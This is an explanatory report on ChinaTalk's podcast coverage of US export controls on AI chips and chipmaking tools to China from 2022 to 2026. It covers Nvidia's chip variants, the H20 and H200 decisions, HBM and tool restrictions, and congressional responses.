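# ChinaTalk's coverage of US semiconductor export controls since October 2022

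## ChinaTalk and the October 2022 chip rules

Jordan Schneider founded and edits ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China, technology and US policy. In October 2022 the United States began requiring government permission to sell China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. ChinaTalk has examined each major change to the rules since then, and Schneider has argued for stricter restrictions. Because the episodes come out quickly, they record what former officials, chip analysts and critics thought of each rule before anyone knew its effects.

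Schneider took a master's degree in economics at Peking University's Yenching Academy. He then worked for the hedge fund Bridgewater and the research firm Rhodium Group, where he was still employed in October 2022. In a 2023 grant application, *Support for Deep Coverage of China and AI*, he described ChinaTalk as a part-time operation that ran on $35,000 a year without outside funding. ChinaTalk now calls itself a hybrid of think tank and media outlet, and lists past grants from funders including the AI developer Anthropic, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that the chip controls aim to slow, and one of the podcast's regular guests is affiliated with CSIS.

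When a rule appears, Schneider records an "emergency" episode. He recorded the first one on chip controls, ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY PODCAST*, on Sunday, October 9, 2022, two days after the rules came out. In December 2024, he and two guests discussed more than 200 pages of new rules on the day of their release. Welch and Schneider (2024) warned readers in *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* that the verdicts were "inevitably provisional". As recently as November 16, 2026, Schneider discussed in *ChinaTalk* a 132-page rule released that morning.

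The same few people return for these episodes. Gregory Allen studies AI policy at CSIS. Dylan Patel runs SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry, and brings figures on who buys what. Chris Miller wrote the history *Chip War*, and Lennart Heim, then at the RAND Corporation, studies the computing power behind AI. Chris McGuire spent a decade at the State Department, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, and handled technology on President Biden's National Security Council. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says "we" when discussing the Biden-era controls, and is to some extent defending his own work. None of them works for a company that sells chips or chipmaking tools to China.

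### How export controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. Its basic tool is the export licence, which a company must obtain before it sends a controlled item to a given country or buyer. Where BIS applies a "presumption of denial", it will normally refuse to grant a licence.

In ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*, Wolf, a former BIS official, compared the export control system to a three-legged stool. The first leg is countrywide controls, which cover a type of item for every buyer in a country. The second is end-user controls, which cover named organisations, whatever they are buying. The third is end-use controls, which depend on what the buyer will do with the item, even if neither the item nor the buyer appears on any list.

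The best-known end-user control is the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that may not receive US-controlled goods without a licence. Officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decide who belongs on it. They can add a name by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one.

The Foreign Direct Product Rule applies US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. Allen explained the idea to Welch and Schneider using the example of a missile that the United States sells to Germany. Even if the Germans repaint it, US law still treats it as American when they try to resell it. In 2020 the Trump administration extended the principle to chips that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made with American equipment, which cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced phone processors.

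BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company privately, by sending it an is-informed letter instead of publishing a rule. Nvidia and AMD, the leading US designers of AI chips, received such letters shortly before the October rules. According to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, the news came out on September 1, 2022, and caused weeks of confusion because it revealed only part of the policy.

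### The two halves of the rules

The full policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), followed on October 7. One half covers finished chips and the other covers the means of making them.

BIS required a licence to export finished chips above a set performance threshold, and computers containing them, to anywhere in China. A separate end-use control covers a wider range of parts if they are going into a Chinese supercomputer, defined as a system with at least 100 petaflops of computing power (100 million billion calculations a second, at 64-bit precision) within 41,600 cubic feet. Because factories outside the United States make most of these chips, BIS wrote two new foreign direct product rules to cover them. It also widened the existing rule for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the AI companies SenseTime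 and Megvii and the National University of Defense Technology.

The other half concerns tools, software and people. BIS put certain chipmaking machines on its control list, 11 types by Wolf's count. It also required a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the exporter knows that it is going to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. Wolf explained that the threshold for processors was features of 16 nanometres or smaller, and for DRAM, the usual working memory of computers, 18 or smaller. BIS set a similar threshold for flash storage. An exporter who does not know what the factory makes has to find out or apply for a licence. The controls also cover parts for Chinese companies that make chipmaking tools.

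The provision on people surprised Wolf most. It required Americans and US companies to get a licence before helping to ship or service equipment for these factories, even if the equipment had no American content. Wolf told ChinaTalk that, for goods with both civilian and military uses, the government had previously restricted what people do only when the work involved weapons of mass destruction.

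BIS was more lenient with some companies operating in China. It promised to judge licence applications case by case for factories there owned by companies from the US or allied countries, and gave firms that assemble or test chips in China for customers elsewhere until April 2023 to adjust. It expected about 1,600 extra licence applications a year for chips and computers, and 50 for the listed machines.

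The two halves depend on each other. As Allen later said on the podcast, refusing to sell China chips has no strategic value if China can make them itself.

### Kevin Wolf on what had changed

Wolf, a guest on the first emergency episode, had run export administration at the Commerce Department under President Obama, according to Akin Gump's *ChinaTalk Podcast Features Kevin Wolf on New Tech Export Controls* (2022). By the time of the episode, he worked at Akin Gump, a law firm, where he represented many of the companies that the rules affected.

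Schneider began with *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), a speech that Biden's adviser gave three weeks before the rules. Sullivan described the old American approach as a "sliding scale", on which the country needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of competitors in key technologies. He now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. Schneider called this the Sullivan tech doctrine.

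Wolf called Sullivan's speech transformational. He said Cold War controls had a broad strategic purpose, but after 1996, when exporting countries set up the Wassenaar Arrangement to coordinate their lists, controls applied to items with an identifiable link to a weapon. Officials would ask whether a chip could withstand radiation, or whether a component worked at a frequency that military radar uses. In 2018 Congress told the agencies to look for "emerging and foundational" technologies outside that framework but did not define what national security meant there. According to Wolf, neither the Trump nor the Biden administration defined it clearly until Sullivan spoke.

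The October rules cover items and services several steps removed from weapons. Modern weapons need advanced computing, which needs advanced chips. Making those chips takes special tools and software, and somebody has to install and service the tools. Each step away from the weapon extends the controls further into ordinary commerce, and Wolf readily agreed that the overwhelming majority of uses for the newly controlled items were commercial.

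Schneider suggested to Wolf that America might simply want a long-term economic edge. Wolf replied that nothing in the rule pointed to that. This is a fair description of the text, since BIS justified the rule by citing nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, military planning and surveillance. Wolf's answer is harder to reconcile with Sullivan's speech, in which he grouped chips with biotechnology and clean energy and called leadership in all three a national security imperative. A government that wants the largest possible lead has no obvious reason to limit its controls to military uses.

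BIS also issued the rules without the usual period for public comment. The 2018 law requires one for controls on emerging technologies, so BIS used other authority, citing an urgent need to counter China's actions, and invited comments afterwards. Sullivan had promised industry a chance to give input "at the right time". Wolf found the immediate effect awkward because companies had no time to work out the consequences for their supply chains. But he suspected that BIS had a good reason it had not given, which was that companies with advance warning would have rushed goods to China. Experience has supported him, with Allen estimating by December 2024 that Chinese factories had stockpiled three to five years' worth of equipment ahead of further controls.

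"It's not a broad decoupling agenda," Wolf said of the rules, meaning that they weren't an attempt to separate the US and Chinese economies. BIS had deliberately left out older types of chip, which still bring in much of the industry's money. That mattered to Wolf because high-technology companies spend roughly 20 to 40% of their income on research, and sales to China help to pay for it. Although the rules had a narrow target, they went well beyond a list of sensitive machines by requiring a licence for any item going to certain factories.

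Wolf still held this favourable view two months later, when Rasser and Wolf (2022) judged in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* that the administration had got the scope, scale and timing right despite some flaws. As a lawyer for the affected companies, Wolf had little commercial reason to write that, so the praise deserves some weight.

Wolf's reservation was about America acting alone. Schneider supposed that the market for chipmaking tools was so tight that a Japanese or Dutch company would not find it worthwhile to stop using American technology and take over the Chinese business. Wolf was less sure. He said that some American components would take years to replace but others could be replaced overnight, and that most of the affected companies had foreign competitors. He expected the rules to work in the short term but weaken over a much longer period as foreign firms filled the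 gap, unless their governments adopted the same controls. His view may be right, but it also matches his clients' interest, since allied controls would stop competitors from taking American sales.

Schneider also asked whether smugglers would carry tens of thousands of Nvidia processors into China. Wolf conceded that enforcement would be very difficult but thought it worth attempting. Schneider predicted that Beijing would push back against the rules, and three years later Schneider and Ottinger (2025) reported in *EMERGENCY POD* that China had announced export controls on rare earths and claimed jurisdiction over the whole AI chip supply chain, much as Washington had done.

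### Lessons from satellites

A month after the Wolf interview, Schneider invited researchers Emily Weinstein and Tim Hwang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) onto ChinaTalk for the November 8, 2022, episode, *Export Controls for AI*. They discussed whether export controls work, whether such controls would work for AI, and whether the government's goals for them were clear.

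Their paper, CSET's *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies*, draws its evidence from decades of US restrictions on rivals' access to satellite technology. Weinstein and Hwang found that the restrictions slowed rivals but seldom stopped them, and that the effect faded as a scarce technology became common. They argued that a determined rival eventually gets the technology, and that controls help determine when. Controls work best where production is concentrated in a few places. For AI, they concluded that controls are "fundamentally limited", though a temporary delay might be valuable.

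Controls on satellites also had a downside. Foreign manufacturers won customers by advertising their products as "ITAR-free", meaning free of US arms-export rules, according to CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures*, a later critique from a Washington think tank.

The satellite history is a discouraging precedent for the October rules if the aim is to hold China below some level of technology permanently, but a fairly encouraging one if the aim is to delay it by some years. Sullivan's "as large of a lead as possible" gives neither a level nor a date, so nobody can say at what point the policy would have succeeded.

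Schneider answered two years later that chips are different because satellite makers in the 1990s could design around American parts, whereas chipmaking tools are too complex for that. His argument about the tools is reasonable by the CSET paper's own test, since the most advanced ones come from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. It is weaker for finished chips, which sell in the hundreds of thousands and fit in a suitcase.

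### Schneider's case for controls

Schneider set out his own reasoning in the December 2024 post, as a chain of four steps:

1. The United States is in strategic competition with China.
2. Semiconductors and AI will shape the century.
3. AI depends on data, algorithms and hardware, and hardware is where liberal democracies stand the best chance of keeping a long-term advantage.
4. Only aggressive government intervention can maintain that advantage.

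The last step matters most, because a person can accept everything before it and still oppose the October rules. An essay published by CNAS (2023), a think tank where Schneider is now an adjunct fellow, did roughly this. It treated access to chips as a powerful form of leverage over Chinese AI, and called the rules a mistake because cutting China off uses up that leverage at once and pushes China to make its own chips sooner. On this view, it would be better to keep China dependent and hold the threat in reserve. But such a threat also gives China a reason to become independent, and Beijing was already committed to technological self-reliance.

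"Government intervention" also covers more than export controls. In his speech, Sullivan promoted $52 billion of support for the American chip industry under the CHIPS Act. Wolf distinguished this kind of "run-faster" strategy from the "keep-away" strategy of controls and insisted that the country needed both. Schneider's four steps support controls in particular only if the delay to China from withholding hardware outweighs the boost to Chinese substitutes and the research money American firms lose, and nobody could have shown that in October 2022.

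In the same post, Schneider called the October 2022 rules "excellent", and prescient because they came before ChatGPT's release, but said it had become clear that the controls were failing to slow China's progress in advanced chipmaking. He blamed late updates and concessions to industry. A reader of the CSET paper might say instead that export controls generally fail in this way. If Schneider's explanation is right, rather than this one, China should have struggled most where the rules had the fewest gaps.

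### Buying time to regulate AI

McGuire has since argued that controls would also help the US regulate AI carefully, a reason that has little to do with weapons. Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, interviewed him on June 16, 2026, days after an is-informed letter from BIS had restricted foreign access to Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5 and the model had gone offline for everyone. McGuire thought the government was right to take the risks of such models seriously but was doing so chaotically. He said that regulating AI at home is hard and that a badly judged rule slows American developers. In his view, a big lead over China would give the US time to deliberate and room for mistakes, while a close race would lead it to regulate in a rush.

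This argument should appeal to people who worry about AI safety and dislike talk of a race, but it makes two large assumptions. The first is that chip controls produce a lead in AI models. McGuire himself complained that Chinese laboratories were using American models to speed up their own research, which chip controls do not prevent. The second is that the pressure to hurry comes mainly from China. McGuire counted three American companies at the frontier, and a longer national lead does not slow the competition among them.

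Most of all, the government has to use the time it has while the United States is ahead. McGuire blamed the confusion of June 2026 largely on a year and a half of inaction during that lead. He guessed that freely downloadable models were about a year behind, which left only around eight months before one matched Mythos, the Anthropic model that he thought had changed minds in Washington about regulation. He said the Biden administration had spent a year discussing the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt only with the international side of the problem.

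## Which AI chips may be sold to China

In October 2022, BIS restricted a finished chip only if it both processed data above a certain rate and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Both speeds matter because companies train large AI models on thousands of chips working together. Nvidia's A100 had a chip-to-chip speed of exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so Nvidia cut it to 400 and sold the result to China as the A800. It later did the same to the more powerful H100 and called the Chinese version the H800.

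Neither chip lost any processing power. DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose models alarmed American investors in January 2025, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

### The October 2023 thresholds

On October 17, 2023, BIS dropped the chip-to-chip test and introduced two new measures. "Total processing performance" is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. "Performance density" is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The second measure stops a seller from splitting a powerful processor into small pieces that each score below the limit.

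A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a density of at least 5.92. BIS also created a lower tier of chips, for which a seller could notify the agency and wait 25 days for an answer. That tier started at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 148 by 16 gives 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Dividing 2,368 by the chip's area, about 814 square millimetres, gives a density of 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold. Nvidia could therefore sell the H20 to China without even notifying BIS.

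Nvidia's published specifications, rounded here, show what it reduced each time:

| Chip | Total processing performance | Chip-to-chip speed (gigabytes a second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,990 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,990 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,830 | 900 | 3.4 |
| H800 | 15,830 | 400 | 3.4 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 15,830 | 900 | 4.8 |

ChinaTalk assessed the new rule three days later in *New Export Controls!* (2023), which carries the byline Pagoda Capital News. Schneider opened by saying that it was irresponsible to record so soon and that the panel's views were "half-baked". Patel called the rule "near perfect" at closing gaps. He expected smugglers to get some chips through, but doubted that anyone could make a version for China that performed anywhere near as well as the chips sold elsewhere.

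Doug O'Laughlin, who writes the chip-industry newsletter Fabricated Knowledge, agreed, because "the memory bandwidth restriction is really the killer". BIS had not restricted memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can read and write its memory. Nvidia introduced the H20 at the start of 2024. Heim told Schneider in August 2025 that the company had "maxed out the specifications that are not controlled".

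Patel was right about computing power, since the H20 has only about a seventh of the H100's. He said that inference, which means running a finished model for its users, would need perhaps ten times as many chips as training, and he was probably right that it would need huge numbers. But he was wrong to say that inference needed the most advanced chips just as training did, because the H20 is poor at training and very good at inference.

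Schneider thought BIS should have spotted the A800 problem ten months earlier and warned Nvidia not to put engineering effort into chips BIS was about to ban. BIS took even longer to act on the H20. According to Heim, many Biden officials wanted to stop its sale, but others in the government disagreed, and they ran out of time. The Trump administration blocked the chip with is-informed letters in April 2025, more than a year after its launch.

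McGuire, who worked on the controls, largely accepted the criticism. He told ChinaTalk that some gaps were unavoidable because the technology changed while officials were drafting the 2022 rules, but that the government failed by responding too slowly. He attributed the delays to industry lobbying, negotiations with allies and a cautious administration.

### How good the H20 was

In July 2025 the Trump administration reversed its ban on H20 sales to China, and in August Trump said Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. He called the chip "obsolete" and said Huawei already made an equivalent. Schneider brought Heim and Miller onto the podcast that week to examine those claims.

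Heim disputed the word "obsolete" because a chip's memory speed can limit how fast it runs a language model. A model generates one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and the chip must read the model's parameters from memory for each token. If the parameters fill 80 gigabytes, a chip that reads 4 terabytes a second can produce at most 50 tokens a second for a single user, however fast it calculates. Training is less sensitive to memory speed because the chip processes many tokens each time it reads the parameters.

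The H20 has six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor, compared with five in the H100. It reads 4 terabytes a second from this memory, while Huawei's best AI chip, the Ascend 910C, reads 3.2. The United States had banned sales of HBM to China in December 2024. Heim added that the H20 had become more useful since its launch, because newer models "think" by writing long passages before they answer and developers also use model-written text to train the next generation.

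Heim considered quantity even more important, saying, "If I could ask for one thing, please reduce the quantity." Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that Huawei could make about 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while projections for H20 sales reached a million.

His argument is strong for inference but weak for training. McGuire rated the Ascend 910C slightly below the H100 on paper. A million H20s, each with a seventh of an H100's computing power, would therefore add about as much raw computing power as 200,000 Ascend 910Cs, but around six times the memory bandwidth. Heim himself said that the H20 was not a great training chip. Whether the United States should have banned the H20 depends on whether the policy was meant to stop China from training advanced models or from using them widely, and Sullivan did not make that clear in his speech.

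Trump also suggested selling a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, with 30 to 50% less performance. Heim replied that chips improve so quickly that such a cut matters little, and that the reduced chip would still be two or three times as good as Huawei's. He said a real downgrade would make the chip about seven times worse.

### The arguments for selling

One argument for sales that Schneider and his guests discussed is that Chinese developers who write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, will stay dependent on American technology. Lutnick had spoken of getting China "addicted". Heim replied that companies need to switch only once, and that Google and others already have. Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, told Schneider in December 2025 that companies could switch within months and that AI made rewriting the software trivial.

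Nobody has settled how hard it is for Chinese companies to switch away from Nvidia. Heim had also said that they found leaving painful and that Huawei's software was poor, which suggests that they do rely on Nvidia for now. Schneider's objection doesn't depend on how hard switching is. He argued that Alibaba or Tencent would not stake its future on Nvidia when one post by Trump could end the supply.

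A second argument is that each Nvidia sale takes revenue from Huawei and slows its progress. Heim answered that phone chips drive most improvements in chipmaking, so China's factories will advance anyway. McGuire thought Beijing could guarantee buyers for every chip Huawei made and let Nvidia meet the remaining demand. Both replies assume that Huawei is short of production capacity, not customers. If more orders would let Huawei make many more chips, American sales would hold it back.

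Schneider summarised a third argument, made by Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery, that China has more to lose from a war over Taiwan if it depends on chips made there. Heim accepted this "on the margin". Schneider thought AI chips would be about the twelfth consideration for a Chinese leader deciding whether to attack Taiwan, after factors such as the state of the army and America's willingness to fight. He added that a large American lead in AI might itself deter an attack.

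Miller pointed out that most of the advanced chips Taiwan sells to China are for phones and PCs, which the AI controls don't cover. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, was also still using its best production lines for phone chips, which he took as a sign that Xi Jinping does not see AI as decisive. The evidence about Xi's priorities is indirect on both Miller's side and Thompson's. In a later exchange with readers, ChinaTalk conceded that Thompson was "not totally off base" and gave him an open invitation to the podcast.

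Some listeners rejected the premise that China's gain is America's loss. One wrote in the same exchange that if the H200 was enough to lose the AI race, "then we deserve to lose". The reply was "but why take the chance?" That reply is persuasive only if refusing to sell costs little. Schneider thinks the cost is small, because Nvidia was worth $4 trillion and could do without another $10 billion of sales. Heim similarly said he would accept H20 sales in return for a real security concession, but 15% of the revenue was "just money".

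### The H200 and the current rules

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25%. The H200 has the full computing power of an H100 and more memory bandwidth than an H20. The think tank FDD (2026) estimated that it is six times as powerful as other American chips allowed into China, which agrees with the table above.

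Alperovitch called the decision "a disaster" on ChinaTalk and compared it to selling supercomputers to the Soviet Union. He argued that chips inside China are more useful to China's army and spies than chips in Malaysia, because neither can put classified data on a foreign cloud. Schneider agreed and added that the sales would strengthen American industry's competitors. Alperovitch also wrongly said that DeepSeek had used H100s that were unrestricted until recently. BIS had restricted the H100 since 2022, and DeepSeek reported using the H800 for V3.

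Other analysts were calmer. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, from Georgetown's ETO research project, described the administration's defence as "strategic obsolescence", in which the United States sells powerful but older chips and keeps the newest for itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the decision a sharp break but thought its importance would depend on what the administration did next.

BIS published the new policy on January 13, 2026. It now considers applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth under 6.5 terabytes a second. The published thresholds now include memory bandwidth, which O'Laughlin thought BIS had restricted in 2023, but the limit is well above the H200's bandwidth. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reported that Chinese buyers must screen their own customers and that an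 independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

BIS approved licences for 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). But US records list the chips as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

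Beijing was holding back Nvidia's H200 chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November, around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. On November 17, Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter but was no longer shipping them (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia did not explain why it had stopped.

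Speakers on ChinaTalk only partly foresaw Beijing's restrictions. When Chinese agencies warned companies about the H20 in August 2025, Schneider said Alibaba would buy it anyway. McGuire later thought Beijing's reluctance was most likely a negotiating ploy, but a year of restrictions is hard to explain as a ploy alone. Alperovitch was more accurate in December, when he said Beijing would limit H200 imports to protect demand for Huawei. In the same episode, Schneider joked that China's Ministry of State Security might save the day by deciding the chips were a CIA plot, but he called that a long shot.

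In June 2026, Brookings' *Ball game's over* argued that years of US restrictions had ended American companies' dominance of the Chinese market. ChinaTalk's guests would say that Beijing wanted its own chips regardless of the restrictions. Either way, China could become dependent on Nvidia, as promised, only with Beijing's consent, which it largely withheld. Because few H200s were delivered, Alperovitch's fears about them also remain mostly untested.

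### Congress

Opponents of the sales have tried to put limits into law, where a president cannot remove them alone. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers satisfy American customers before selling to countries such as China. Schneider noted that Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft supported it, after technology companies had spent months keeping quiet for fear of losing access to Nvidia's chips. Nvidia lobbied against the bill with White House support, and Congress left it out of the 2025 defence bill.

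Representative Brian Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act that December. According to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025), it would require the government to notify Congress before chips at least as capable as the H20 went to adversaries, much as it does for arms sales. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that Mast's committee approved the bill 42–2 in January 2026. Senator Jim Banks got his version into the Senate's defence bill in July.

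Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the measure to the final defence bill. This version would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The measure had not become law by December 4. If it passes, BIS could keep licensing the H200 unless Congress objects.

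### Huawei, Nvidia and whether the controls work

In the autumn of 2025, McGuire gave ChinaTalk its most detailed argument that the controls work. He measured each side by its total computing power, the number of chips multiplied by the power of each. Nvidia's best chip was then about four times as powerful as Huawei's. Huawei's published plans included no chip better than the 910C until the end of 2027, when Nvidia expected to have one 26 times as powerful as Huawei's.

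To match Nvidia's 2027 output, Huawei would need about 200 million chips. McGuire estimated that making them would take 11 million silicon wafers, assuming that 30% of the processors worked and 75% of those survived packaging. TSMC produces about 17 million wafers a year for all its customers. A news report said Huawei would double its output to 600,000 Ascends in 2026, which implied about 300,000 for 2025, close to Lutnick's figure.

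The estimate relies on both companies' plans and assumes they make only their best chips, but the gap is so large that even big errors would not close it. McGuire also saw reason to distrust stronger claims about Huawei, because American sellers gained by exaggerating how good China's chips were once Washington agreed to allow sales of chips slightly better than China's best.

The licence records from 2026 support his claim about scarcity. In six months, companies applied to send China 3.4 million chips, more than five times Huawei's expected output for the whole year. Some applicants may have asked for more than they needed because they expected refusals, but even a quarter of that number would exceed Huawei's production. James reported in August that domestic chips were taking over the Chinese market, which is compatible with a severe shortage. Schneider had made the same point when Nvidia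 complained about its falling share, saying that Huawei can have a larger share of a much smaller market.

In April 2026, Republican committee chairmen Crawford and Mast said after a classified briefing that the controls had strengthened America's advantage (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China*, 2026). They published no figures, and Mast was already sponsoring a bill to tighten the controls.

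In December 2025, Schneider cited an estimate that the United States and its allies had 13 times China's computing power. In the same conversation, Alperovitch put the best Chinese models at most 12 months behind. If both were right, a huge lead in hardware was producing only a modest lead in models, although China might have been closer still without the controls.

McGuire's evidence also concerns Huawei's chip manufacturing more than the thresholds for Nvidia's chips. In 2019, Huawei designed what was on paper the most powerful AI chip in the world, and TSMC made it. By McGuire's account, after Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC, Huawei made no new AI chips until 2024, and those were substantially worse. He named memory as Huawei's tightest constraint and chipmaking tools as the next risk, and restrictions on Nvidia's sales affect neither.

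## Chipmaking tools, memory and the case for broader controls

Selling China a chipmaking machine gives it more than selling it a single processor, because the machine can produce processors for years. In the October 2023 episode from Pagoda Capital News, Schneider called the restrictions on chipmaking tools "the real beast". His guests complained most about the 1980i, a tool from the Dutch company ASML.

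The 1980i is a lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light. ASML's newest models use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and China cannot buy them. The 1980i uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which prints coarser lines. A factory can print finer lines with it by printing one layer in several passes, although this takes more steps and spoils more chips. According to Patel, TSMC used essentially this machine for its own 7-nanometre chips.

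The 2022 rules aimed to stop Chinese factories from making processors at the 14-nanometre generation or more advanced ones. (Wolf's figure of 16 refers to the same generation, and smaller numbers mean denser chips.) Yet Patel said SMIC could freely import the 1980i throughout the first year of the controls, which he called a "humongous loophole". In January 2023 he had predicted that these imports would take SMIC to 7 nanometres, and later that year Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC chip.

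His account needs correcting because SMIC was already selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022, three months before the first rules, as Allen wrote in CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. Imports of the 1980i under those rules therefore explain how SMIC expanded production, but not how it reached 7 nanometres. Allen also wrote that SMIC had once expected to process hundreds of thousands of 7-nanometre wafers a month, but was stuck in the low tens of thousands at the end of 2024.

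O'Laughlin thought the October 2023 update should cover the 1980i. ASML first said it did not, then told investors to expect a loss of at least 10% of its Chinese sales. Schneider pointed to another gap. Americans could no longer service tools in China's advanced factories, but the new rules did not stop foreign companies from doing so.

### The December 2024 rule

BIS next tightened the tool controls on December 2, 2024. In a conversation with Patel and Allen that he and Welch published, Schneider said he could not give the new rules more than a C+. He acknowledged real steps forward but called the late release "deeply harmful" and thought the rules made far too many concessions to industry. Allen considered them undeniably stronger than the 2023 version, but said that Chinese buyers look for loopholes all year while the US government updates its rules only once.

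The biggest addition to the controls was high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel estimated that HBM made up roughly half the cost of making an Nvidia H100, and said China was further behind in making it than in making processors. Huawei relied mainly on Samsung for its supply. BIS now required a licence, with a presumption of denial, to send HBM to anyone in China if it moves more than 3.3 gigabytes a second for each square millimetre of its package. In practice, only HBM2, a type from 2016, falls below that limit, and Chinese companies may not put even HBM2 into AI chips. The ban did not cover memory already attached to a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20.

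BIS gave sellers a month before the HBM ban took effect, and Schneider predicted that planeloads of memory would fly to China over the holidays. Patel attributed the delay to the sellers' unsold stock, much of it an older type that Nvidia, Google and Amazon no longer wanted. That month probably mattered less than the previous four. Reuters had reported in late July that HBM was a likely target, and Chinese companies were stockpiling by early August, according to CSIS.

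BIS also extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule to chipmaking equipment that contains even one chip made with American tools. Nearly every chip meets that description, so the rule could in principle cover any such machine in the world, including a Chinese one. Allen thought the real targets were American and allied companies that ship from third countries. Patel said that Lam Research had greatly expanded production in Malaysia and that Applied Materials and KLA had done the same in Singapore. Japan and the Netherlands received exemptions because they had their own controls. Tokyo Electron could therefore ship from Japan under Japanese rules, but its shipments from Malaysia fell under American ones. South Korea received no exemption.

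The third part added 140 organisations to the Entity List, most of them Chinese toolmakers and their subsidiaries. BIS left out CXMT, China's leading maker of DRAM, although Patel said it bought more equipment than any other Chinese company and had an HBM subsidiary about a year from production. Patel also said CXMT had relabelled its 17-nanometre process as 18.5 to get around the 2022 controls, which applied at 18 and below. The new rule is based on measurements of the memory cell itself, so relabelling a process no longer avoids the controls.

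Allen called CXMT's omission "baffling" because the United States was banning foreign HBM while sparing the Chinese company with the best chance of replacing it. He later attributed the omission to CXMT's value as a customer, and mentioned an unconfirmed report that Japan had argued for leaving the company off. The criticism soon became less urgent. TrendForce's *CXMT’s Rapid Expansions Impacted by US Export Controls* (2025) judged that further American rules in January 2025 covered all of CXMT's manufacturing processes, and reported that US suppliers began withdrawing staff from its factories in February.

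### End-use controls against countrywide controls

Most of these gaps go back to a choice BIS made in 2022. It restricted sales of the most specialised tools to all of China, but restricted many others only if the buyer makes advanced chips. Many of those other tools work equally well for 28-nanometre chips, which BIS allows, and 7-nanometre chips, which it does not. A buyer can therefore promise to make 28-nanometre chips and then use the tools to make 7-nanometre ones. Patel's firm SemiAnalysis accused SMIC of doing this, and industry sources told Allen that Chinese chipmakers bought American equipment through shell companies.

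Officials had suggested that they left some Huawei factories off the Entity List because those factories were not yet making advanced chips. Patel also pointed out that a factory buys its machines before it makes anything, so by the time BIS has proof, most of the equipment has arrived.

Allen saw the 140 additions as an admission that end-use controls had fallen short. He argued that if selling to these companies for advanced production was already illegal, BIS should not have needed to name them. He thought the end-use controls had some effect, because SMIC was still short of equipment, but he called countrywide controls "unambiguously most effective". Countrywide controls are also much easier to enforce. Their drawback is that they block sales of equipment for making older chips, which Wolf had praised BIS for leaving alone.

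### What toolmakers' sales show

Patel used the toolmakers' sales as evidence that the controls were failing. He said investors panicked in October 2022, until companies noticed the loopholes in them and Chinese orders surged. China's share of the major toolmakers' sales rose from around 30% to the high 40s, peaking at 49% at some companies.

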